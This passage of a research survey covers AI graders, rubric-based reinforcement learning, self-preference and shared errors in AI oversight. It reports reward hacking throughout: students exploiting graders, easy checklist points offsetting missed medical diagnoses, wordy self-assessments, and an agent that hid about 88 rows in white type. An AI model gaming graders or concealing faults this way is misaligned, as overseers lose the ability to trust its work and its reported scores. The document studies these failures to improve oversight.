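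More accurate graders can be easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to check mathematical answers against the known solution. On difficult cases, the fine-tuned grader recognised 62 percent of correct answers, up from 49 percent, and accepted fewer wrong ones. But a student trained with it learned to exploit it after about 450 training steps, while a student trained with the original version did not. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that researchers can often predict which of a grader's weaknesses a student will exploit first. They do this from how often the student already produces answers that would exploit each weakness and how often the grader accepts those answers.

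A grader's marks also have to distinguish between a student's answers. In the form of reinforcement learning that Liu and colleagues used, the student learns from differences between the marks for its answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when all eight get the same mark. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b judge each rubric item either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale made its judgments less accurate in all four settings but produced better students in seven of eight comparisons, often by a small margin. However, the final marks came from gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues' student fooled.

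*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a grader's accuracy strongly predicts how well it picks the best of several answers a model has already written. The answers graded in this use are mostly ordinary ones, much like those in an accuracy test. In reinforcement learning, the results also depended on whether the grader and the model being trained came from the same model family.

Grader accuracy also matters in training when graders differ widely. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 students on school arithmetic, using graders that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how often each grader accepted a 0.5-billion-parameter student's answers to 200 new problems, and how many were correct, before and after 150 training steps.

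| Grader | Accepted by the grader | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The better a grader could tell correct answers from incorrect ones before training, the less the students fooled it, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of student and grader. But no pairing clearly improved a student's accuracy. When rewarded using the known answers instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter student gained 5.4 points. The smaller student's gain was small enough to be chance, so the graders may not be the reason it failed to improve.

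A simple method was enough for Wang's students. The 7-billion-parameter grader accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last sum, which came to 31 instead of 41.

A student can also exploit the rubric instead of the grader. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a student trained to answer medical questions earned points for each item on a checklist, so it could make up for a missed diagnosis or referral with easy advice. Its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A grader from the same model family as the training grader also showed a drop, but a smaller one.

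Stronger graders do not solve this problem if they follow the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare a trained medical model with its untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

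## DR Tulu and research planners: small models trained and graded with rubrics

Student models can exploit a rubric, as the medical models did when they collected easy checklist points. Developers still use rubrics because a research report has no single correct answer that a program could check. They also expect a rubric to limit how much a grader can reward style.

### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

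A grader that compares two reports as a whole can simply pick the one whose tone and layout it likes. A rubric replaces this overall judgment with narrower questions, such as whether the report names a particular clinical trial. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. They scored each report as follows:

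score = sum of (weight × mark) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

The grader marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Suppose a report on solar panels should give two efficiency figures (weight 2) and name their sources (weight 1), and should not include irrelevant computer code (weight −1). A report with one figure, its source and some irrelevant code scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33, regardless of how well it is written.

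Style can still affect the result. A criterion such as "explains the topic clearly" is a matter of taste, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy any criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the ways students exploit rubric graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier experiment in which students fooled the grader with wordy assessments of their own work.

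Specific criteria should be harder to exploit than vague ones. When a model wrote rubrics from memory, only 22 percent of its criteria stated a definite fact that the report should contain. When it had search results, the share rose to 56 percent. Shao and colleagues then trained the same early version of their model for 500 steps with different rubrics. Its average benchmark score was 54.7 before this training, 54.8 after training with the same general rubric for every question, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory and 56.7 with rubrics based on searches. The scores follow the expected order, but the differences are small.

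### Which models trained and graded DR Tulu

DR Tulu started as Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It first learned to search and write by imitating about 16,000 examples, then went through reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. For each question it wrote eight reports. GPT-4.1 read all eight and added criteria for strengths or faults that the existing rubric missed. For example, if some reports copied their sources word for word to score well on citations, a new criterion could penalise that. The training process discarded new criteria that gave every report the same score and kept at most five of the others. Updating the rubrics this way raised the average score by up to two points over fixed rubrics.

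| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Wrote most of the first training examples | GPT-5 |
| Converted about 1,000 reports from another research system into examples | GPT-4.1 |
| Wrote the initial rubrics for about 5,000 questions (the rest came with rubrics) | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Updated the rubrics during training | GPT-4.1 |
| Marked the reports during training | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Graded the ResearchQA benchmark | GPT-4.1-mini |
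| Graded the HealthBench benchmark | GPT-4.1 |
| Graded the ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearchBench benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 models |

OpenAI models therefore did nearly all the teaching and graded two of the four benchmarks. The grader for ResearchQA was the same model whose scores DR Tulu had trained on. Google's Gemini models, which had no part in the training, graded the other two benchmarks. People wrote or checked the rubrics for all four.

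### DR Tulu's scores

ScholarQA-CS2 tests models on summarizing scientific literature, HealthBench covers medical questions, ResearchQA covers scholarly questions from many fields, and DeepResearchBench covers general topics. The table groups the benchmarks by grader.

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 (Gemini) | DeepResearchBench (Gemini) | HealthBench (OpenAI) | ResearchQA (OpenAI) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
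| GPT-5 with OpenAI's search | 74.8 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 65.8 |
| DR Tulu | 88.3 | 45.4 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 69.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 74.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's search tools | 61.1 | 50.3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 51.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion parameters) | 46.5 | 40.6 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

DR Tulu averages 0.7 points higher than OpenAI Deep Research, at about a thousandth of the cost per question. Its lead comes entirely from ScholarQA-CS2, and it trails on the other three benchmarks. The gaps on HealthBench and ResearchQA could be due to chance, because the OpenAI systems answered only 100 questions on each to save money. DR Tulu also beat its main teacher, GPT-5, by 14 points when both used the same search tools. GPT-5 matched DR Tulu when it used OpenAI's own search, so its lower score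 with the shared tools probably reflects the tools or instructions more than its ability.

The ScholarQA-CS2 score is the average of four parts. Two of them are citation precision, which measures whether the cited sources are relevant to the claims, and citation recall, which measures whether the claims have sources that support them.

| System | Rubric | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall |
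|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5 with OpenAI's search | 92.3 | 93.8 | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 91.5 | 95.6 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 83.1 | 98.3 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 89.5 | 96.4 | 0 | 0 |

(The four parts for OpenAI Deep Research average 76.9, not the published 79.6, which may have two digits swapped.)

DR Tulu scores about the same as the OpenAI systems on the rubric itself, and most of its advantage comes from citations. If ScholarQA-CS2 counted only the rubric and relevance, the averages over the four benchmarks would be 67.4 for DR Tulu, 68.4 for OpenAI Deep Research and 70.4 for GPT-5. DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch, which gives no citations, would shrink from 15.6 points to 5.8.

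### Checks that don't depend on OpenAI graders

A Gemini grader found DR Tulu's citations better, but the comparison favored DR Tulu. Part of its training separately rewarded citations that support their claims. It also cites the exact passage it found, while the OpenAI systems give only web addresses, so Shao and colleagues had to fetch the pages themselves. Any page that loaded badly could have lowered those systems' scores.

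Preference leakage seems to explain little of DR Tulu's results. Its rubric score on ScholarQA-CS2 was 9 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, even though a Gemini model was grading. Its lead over Tongyi DeepResearch is 6.6 and 9.0 points on the benchmarks with OpenAI graders. With Gemini graders, the lead is 4.8 points on DeepResearchBench and 2.9 on the ScholarQA-CS2 rubric. Some leakage could produce this difference, but so could the different questions. Separating the two explanations would require both graders to mark the same reports.

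Shao and colleagues also repeated the first 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning using Qwen3-8B instead of the GPT models to write the new criteria and mark the reports. The average score rose from about 54 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models, so most of the improvement did not require OpenAI's marks. The GPT-trained version's advantage was slightly larger with OpenAI graders (1.0 and 2.5 points) than with Gemini graders (0.5 and 1.0), though differences this small could easily be chance. The experiment can't rule out the influence of a style learned earlier, since both versions had already been trained to copy GPT-5's examples.

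Style has even less room to affect the grade on short factual questions with known answers. GPT-4.1 graded these too, but it only had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one. On three such tests, Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools averaged 47.5 percent. The average rose to 58.0 after supervised fine-tuning and to 61.3 after reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning used only long reports. DR Tulu had therefore become better at finding facts. These tests did not include the OpenAI or Google systems, so the scores can't confirm how it ranks against them.

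Shao and colleagues also tested the systems on rare genetic diseases, using 47 questions based on facts that medical experts had already established about 24 harmful gene variants. GPT-4.1 checked whether each report contained those facts. The GPT-5 and Gemini systems found more of them than DR Tulu did. DR Tulu's advantage was again in its use of sources, and it was competitive in how well it supported its claims with evidence.

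Training rewards were a poor guide to benchmark performance. A version that skipped supervised fine-tuning earned the highest reward from GPT-4.1-mini but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model had learned preferences particular to GPT-4.1-mini, or that its reports were so poor that the grader chose between them on superficial features.

### Research plans graded by a copy of the student

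Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did not use a stronger model to mark answers during training. Their student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. It learned to write research plans, such as a plan for automatically improving the manuals that language models use to operate software tools. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and Claude 4 Sonnet selected the best ten criteria for each goal. A frozen copy of the untrained student then marked the plans:

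reward = criteria satisfied ÷ total criteria − penalty for exceeding 750 words or breaking the format

The copy saw the rubric and a reference solution, while the student saw only the goal, so the copy could grade plans that it could not have written. For each criterion, it also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding needless cost. The criterion counted only if that part followed all seven.

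In the main test, 25 machine learning experts compared plans by the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. After one annotator used a language model in a pilot, Goel and colleagues banned language models and hid instructions in the guidelines to catch anyone who pasted the task into one.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70 percent of comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points. When all three experts agreed, its plans won 31 times and lost twice. Its average mark rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts usually found its plans sounder and better at meeting the requirements, but preferred them for clarity in only 44 percent of comparisons and for feasibility in 36 percent.

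The student's loss of feasibility matches a weakness of its grader. As training went on, the frozen copy gave the plans higher marks for avoiding needless cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave them lower ones. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge, and the plans filled up with superfluous detail. The rubric had not prevented reward hacking, but comparison with a stronger grader showed when to stop, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

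In one experiment, copying a larger model's style did not improve a smaller model's rubric score. Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on solutions written by Llama 4 Maverick. It picked up their style, down to the same opening word, but the share of criteria it satisfied, as graded by Claude 4 Sonnet, fell from 12.0 to 3.4 percent. Reinforcement learning with rubrics raised the share to 29.7 percent. Because Claude was not related to Llama, the experiment did not test for preference leakage.

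### How far the graders agreed

Goel and colleagues also had GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet compare plans by the trained and untrained models, with much the same instructions as the experts. The table shows how often each grader chose the trained model's plan on the full set of machine learning goals, and how well it agreed with the experts' majority verdict on the 100 goals they judged.

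| Grader | Preferred the trained model | Same verdict as the experts | Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 62.2% | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.8% | 50.0% | 0.08 |

Gemini matched the experts almost as often as GPT-5-Thinking did, but mostly because both Gemini and the experts usually chose the trained model. The three graders agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (0.04 to 0.14), but they agreed more (about 0.4) when they marked individual plans against the rubrics. A rubric seems to make graders more consistent, even where they disagree about which plan is better.

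A grader's rubric scores can contradict its overall judgments. On medical goals, training raised the share of criteria that Claude marked as satisfied from 38.8 to 43.5 percent, but when Claude compared the plans directly, it chose the trained model's plan only 28.5 percent of the time. The two measures conflicted in the same way on goals from recent preprints. Either the rubrics left out something that Claude penalized in the direct comparisons, such as the added complexity, or its overall judgments were unreliable. The second explanation is plausible because Claude agreed poorly with the experts on machine learning goals.

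### GPT-5-Thinking stayed ahead

The same three models used the rubrics to grade plans by many models, including themselves. Each column shows one grader's marks for the machine learning goals, as the percentage of criteria satisfied.

| Model that wrote the plans | Claude 4 Sonnet's marks | Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks | GPT-5-Thinking's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 36.7 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
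| Trained Qwen3-30B | 30.2 | 40.9 | 23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 26.8 | 39.9 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.1 | 44.7 | 24.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.2 | 39.0 | 21.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 23.2 | 35.6 | 18.1 |

GPT-5-Thinking's plans ranked first with every grader, so self-preference alone doesn't explain its lead over the trained student. The lead was 6.5 points with Claude as the grader, 16.3 with Gemini, and 22.3 when GPT-5-Thinking graded its own plans.

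The student beat Claude 4 Sonnet with all three graders, but it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro only when Claude graded. Claude's scores may have favoured the student, because Claude had helped select the rubrics and Goel and colleagues had used its scores to decide when to stop training. The student's improvement over the untrained model is better established, since all three graders and the experts found it.

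### Self-preference and generous marks

The scores for Gemini and Claude also suggest some self-preference. GPT-5-Thinking scored Gemini's plans 3.0 points higher than Claude's. Gemini scored its own plans 5.7 points higher than Claude's, while Claude scored the two almost equally. Compared with GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini and Claude each shifted the gap about 3 points in their own favour. This comparison is only rough, because Gemini gave every model higher scores, which stretches the differences between them.

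*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that graders favoured their own answers even when marking against a rubric. A grader still has to decide whether a passage satisfies each criterion, and a familiar solution can look more complete than it is.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares a rubric grader with human graders on professional work. Its benchmark has 25 tasks in which an AI agent builds a financial model, a spreadsheet used, for example, to value a company or plan its takeover. Experts needed about 18 hours per task on average. People graded spreadsheets from 10 of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all 25.

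With a detailed rubric, the correlation between Sonnet's marks and the human marks rose from 0.204 to 0.627. Squaring these figures shows that Sonnet's marks could predict about 39 percent of the variation in human marks, up from about 4 percent. Some of this gain may come from a weak starting point, because someone without financial expertise wrote the short instructions Sonnet used when it had no rubric.

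Correlation shows whether two graders rank work similarly, not whether their marks are equally high. A grader that adds 15 points to every mark keeps its correlation unchanged. Sonnet did mark AI agents' work too generously, even with the rubric:

| Agent | Human marks (10 tasks) | Sonnet 4.6's marks (25 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not graded | 84.0 |
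| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not graded | 63.5 |

The human experts' spreadsheets averaged 77.2, so people ranked both agents below the experts, while the agents would appear to have done better by Sonnet's marks. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Some faults were also hard to see. For example, one agent had replaced a standard spreadsheet function with about 88 hidden rows labeled in white type.

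Goel and colleagues found the opposite error: their graders were too strict. When experts considered a criterion satisfied, the model graders agreed only 22 to 49 percent of the time. The graders had to look for broken guidelines, while the experts often accepted a criterion as met even when the plan met it imperfectly. So whether a rubric grader is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on its instructions and on how visible the faults are.

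Sonnet scored Opus, a model from its own family, 21 points above the human average, compared with 17 points above for GPT-5.4. Family preference could explain the difference, but so could faults that Sonnet missed, since people judged that six of Opus's ten spreadsheets would need rebuilding from scratch, compared with two of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet also ranked itself slightly above Opus. Krumdick and colleagues left Sonnet out of one analysis because they saw significant self-evaluation bias, but the size of that bias is unknown without human marks for Sonnet's own spreadsheets.

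## Related models as overseers: inherited preferences and shared mistakes

A model that marks research reports too generously does limited harm if people also read the reports. The stakes are higher in scalable oversight, where AI systems supervise other AI systems because people can't check everything. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making AI safe, and build a safety case (an argument that a system is safe) for each new generation of agents. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks. The paper argues that the resulting safety cases could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research.

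Such a pipeline has more roles than teacher, student and grader, and one model family can fill two of them at several points:

| Stage | What a model does | Risk if a relative has a second role |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Writes examples for the new model | A relative that grades the new model may reward the inherited style |
| Building graders | Supplies verdicts for a small grader to learn from | The small grader may overrate answers by its teacher |
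| Training rewards | Marks the new model's answers | A relative that gives the final marks may miss the same tricks |
| Testing and auditing | Checks the new model's answers or reasoning | If the new model is a relative, both may make the same mistakes |
| Safety research | Proposes and tests ways to correct models | A relative that scores the results may share the researcher's blind spots |

The new model may then grade its successor or write data for it, so an error at any of these points can reach the next generation.

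### Small graders that copy their teacher's preferences

Large commercial models are expensive and hard to control as graders, so developers often train a small open-weight model on a large model's verdicts. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the small grader also learns to favour the large model's answers, a tendency they call teacher preference bias.

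Two copies of Mistral-7B were fine-tuned on comments and verdicts about the same pairs of answers, one using GPT-4's and the other GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 had written some of the answers. One test used MT-bench questions on which people had compared an answer by GPT-4 with another model's. The other test, OffsetBias, used pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer, following instructions to go off topic, include errors or leave things out, and another model had written the better one.

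| Grader | Chose GPT-4's answer on MT-bench | Correct on OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62.8% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B before training | Not reported | 32.2% |
| Mistral-7B taught by GPT-3.5 | 66.5% | 26.9% |
| Mistral-7B taught by GPT-4 | 75.3% | 18.2% |
| Mistral-7B taught by GPT-4, with the remedy below | 68.7% | 39.1% |

The grader taught by GPT-4 chose GPT-4's answers 12.5 points more often than people did. Ties may explain part of this gap, because the human figure counts them as losses for GPT-4, while the small grader had to pick a winner. This difference doesn't affect the 8.8-point gap between the two trained graders. On OffsetBias, even the untrained Mistral preferred the bad answer about two thirds of the time, so only the further drop in accuracy after training is evidence of the teacher's influence.

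Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the bias. On the full set of MT-bench comparisons, the grader taught by GPT-4 agreed with people 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the one taught by GPT-3.5.

The comments alone passed on some of the bias. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training pairs where both teachers gave the same verdict, the difference on OffsetBias shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0. GPT-4's comments tended to praise features typical of its own answers, such as depth and extensive citations. In one case, the small grader rewarded a vivid, knowledgeable answer even though it was off topic.

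Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add an assistant, a cheaper model with no particular bias toward GPT-4's answers. The assistant grades the same training pairs, and they use the verdicts on which it agrees with GPT-4 to train another model to estimate how much better one answer is than the other. They drop pairs with a small estimated difference, since GPT-4's verdict on those is more likely to reflect bias. The assistant then lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's comment to account for them.

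With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on OffsetBias more than doubled, and agreement with people on MT-bench rose slightly. Qwen2.5-7B, which is unrelated to GPT-4, worked nearly as well, at 37.3 percent on OffsetBias. But the new grader still chose the bad answer more often than not. The gain depended heavily on the cut-off for dropping pairs, with a looser cut-off giving 27.7 percent and a stricter one 23.9. Liu and colleagues compared the cut-offs on the same tests they report, so the improvement could be smaller on new material.

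### A small grader that served better than a larger one

A small grader's accuracy matters less if the grader only has to provide useful rewards. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training with a 1.7-billion-parameter grader produced a better student than training with an 8-billion-parameter one.

The small grader, Qwen3-1.7B, takes a question, an answer and one rubric criterion as input. A simple classifier called a probe then converts the model's internal activity at the last token into a probability that the answer meets the criterion, so the model never writes a verdict. Only the probe is trained, using 3,766 yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o on 500 answers, which cost about $2.43.

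Xie and colleagues used different graders to train copies of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 1,600 science questions. GPT-4o then used rubrics to mark each student's answers to 100 new questions.

| Grader used in training | Student's score from GPT-4o | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| Probe on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
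| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| Qwen3-8B with written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter grader took less than a tenth as long to grade as the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. Its lead in the students' scores is less certain because the two intervals overlap widely.

The probe and the larger model differed in training as well as size, since only the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels. On a fixed set of science answers, the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts had an agreement score of 0.609 with GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect, while probes on the small model reached about 0.835.

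A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4o even more closely, at 0.864, but it produced the weakest trained student in the table. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from that student's training and found that the probe had scored every answer near the maximum, so the student had almost nothing to learn from.

In this experiment, "better" means closer to GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels and the student's final marks, so if it wrongly judged that an answer met a criterion, the same error could appear in the labels, affect the reward and raise the student's final mark. The earlier example of the Llama student trained against a copy of gpt-oss-120b shows how serious this problem can be.

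Xie and colleagues ran checks that make a failure on that scale unlikely. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, members of their team preferred the student trained with the small probe 72 times and the untrained model 6 times. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test with known answers, the same student's accuracy rose from 33.5 to 38.8 percent. These checks show that training helped, but neither included the student trained with the 8-billion-parameter grader, so the only evidence that the small probe did better than the large grader is GPT-4o's marks. People or an unrelated grader could test this directly by comparing the two trained students' answers blind.

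### Measuring how far two models share mistakes

A grader often accepts a mistake that it would have made itself, even if it doesn't favour any particular style. Choosing a grader from another developer may not help, because separately developed models can still make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this overlap for multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

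similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' accuracies. The first product is the chance that two independent models are both right, and the rest is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

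Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or 0.653. Both models are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12. If they pick the same wrong option on 10 of those 12, they agree on 82 questions, and their similarity is (0.82 − 0.653) ÷ 0.347, or 0.48. If they pick the same wrong option on only 4 of the 12, their similarity falls to 0.31. An older measure, based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, would give both cases the same score. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

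Goel and colleagues used the measure to test nine models as graders. The graders marked free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the solutions. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 percent against 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

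All nine graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three smaller graders. Shared errors would produce this kind of correlation, but the result doesn't establish the cause, and multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect stand-in for the accuracy of written answers.

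### When a difference between models helps

Shared mistakes also limit what one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a large model learns from labels produced by a smaller one, and often becomes more accurate than its teacher. Usually the large model teaches the small one. Researchers study the reversed arrangement as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

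Goel and colleagues paired four small teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. The students averaged 75.1 percent before training. The teachers, which had been fine-tuned for each task, averaged 79.2 percent, and students trained on their labels reached 82.5 percent.

Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from their teacher's. When both make the same mistake on a question, the teacher's label repeats the mistake rather than correcting it. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student.

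To see where the gains came from, the researchers also trained each student on the correct labels, then looked at the questions that this version got wrong but the small teacher got right. Students trained on the teacher's labels answered 42.2 percent of these correctly, which suggests that they had learned something new from the teacher. Some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs, since any retrained model will correct a few of another version's errors.

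Such differences may be getting rarer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open-weight models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Comparing models from different developers rules out direct descent but not a shared teacher. If developers all buy synthetic data generated by the same large model, that data could pass the model's mistakes to models that look unrelated.

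### Nine graders worth two votes

A common safeguard is to let several graders vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In three of the four tests, the models judged short texts, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, they picked the better of two answers, and each pair had a fixed solution.

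Kohli used a formula from survey research:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but as only one if their errors always coincide (*r* = 1). On the MNLI test, *r* was 0.391, so the nine graders counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation would never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

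| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single grader | Expected from independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority was clearly less accurate than the best single grader on three of the tests. Nobody knows in advance which grader is best, so a panel still offers some protection against picking a bad one. But even a unanimous vote doesn't make a verdict nearly certain. On MNLI, all nine graders gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that the rate would have been about 0.02 percent with independent graders.

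Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. At least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the MNLI items. On the rest, models that side with a large minority of people count as sharing a mistake. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on those 179 items, and it did worst on RewardBench, where the answers are fixed. Asking the graders to reason before answering increased the overlap on MNLI and reduced the panel to 1.94 votes.

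On MNLI, model family was a poor guide to shared errors. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two OpenAI or two Meta models and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. A panel with the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel of nine models was worth. On RewardBench, errors were more correlated within families than between them, by 0.11. Preferences between answers may depend more on family than judgments of fact do, but a panel with two pairs of related models is weak evidence for that.

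*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* connects shared errors to lenient grading. It measured how often 18 models failed together on questions that most other models got right. Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini then graded the models' answers to other questions. When a grader shared more errors with a model, it tended to wrongly approve that model's answers more often, relative to the grader's usual record. The correlations were about 0.5 on law and business questions and 0.45 in mathematics. However, a weak model gives more wrong answers to approve, so differences in ability could explain part of this link.

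Weighting the graders' votes recovers little of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes. In the same study, a simple majority of the three graders was right 84.7 percent of the time. Giving more weight to accurate graders raised this to 88.1 percent, and penalising shared errors as well raised it only to 88.2 percent. Kohli's best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent graders. These methods can only favour some votes over others, so they can't produce a correct verdict that none of the graders reached.

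### Auditors from the same family and from others

A second model can review the first model's reasoning instead of voting. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) expected reviewers from another family to do this better because they should be less likely to share the first model's weaknesses.

Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue: a claim that most people chose a certain option, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion. An auditor then read the question, the cue, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The auditor was not instructed to look for bias. For the same-family comparison, Qwen2.5-72B audited the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

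The table averages the published accuracies over the four cues, each tested on 200 questions.

| Auditor | Answering alone | As auditor | Model audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.6% | 80.7% | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% | Qwen2.5-72B |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% | Qwen2.5-72B |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% | Qwen2.5-72B |
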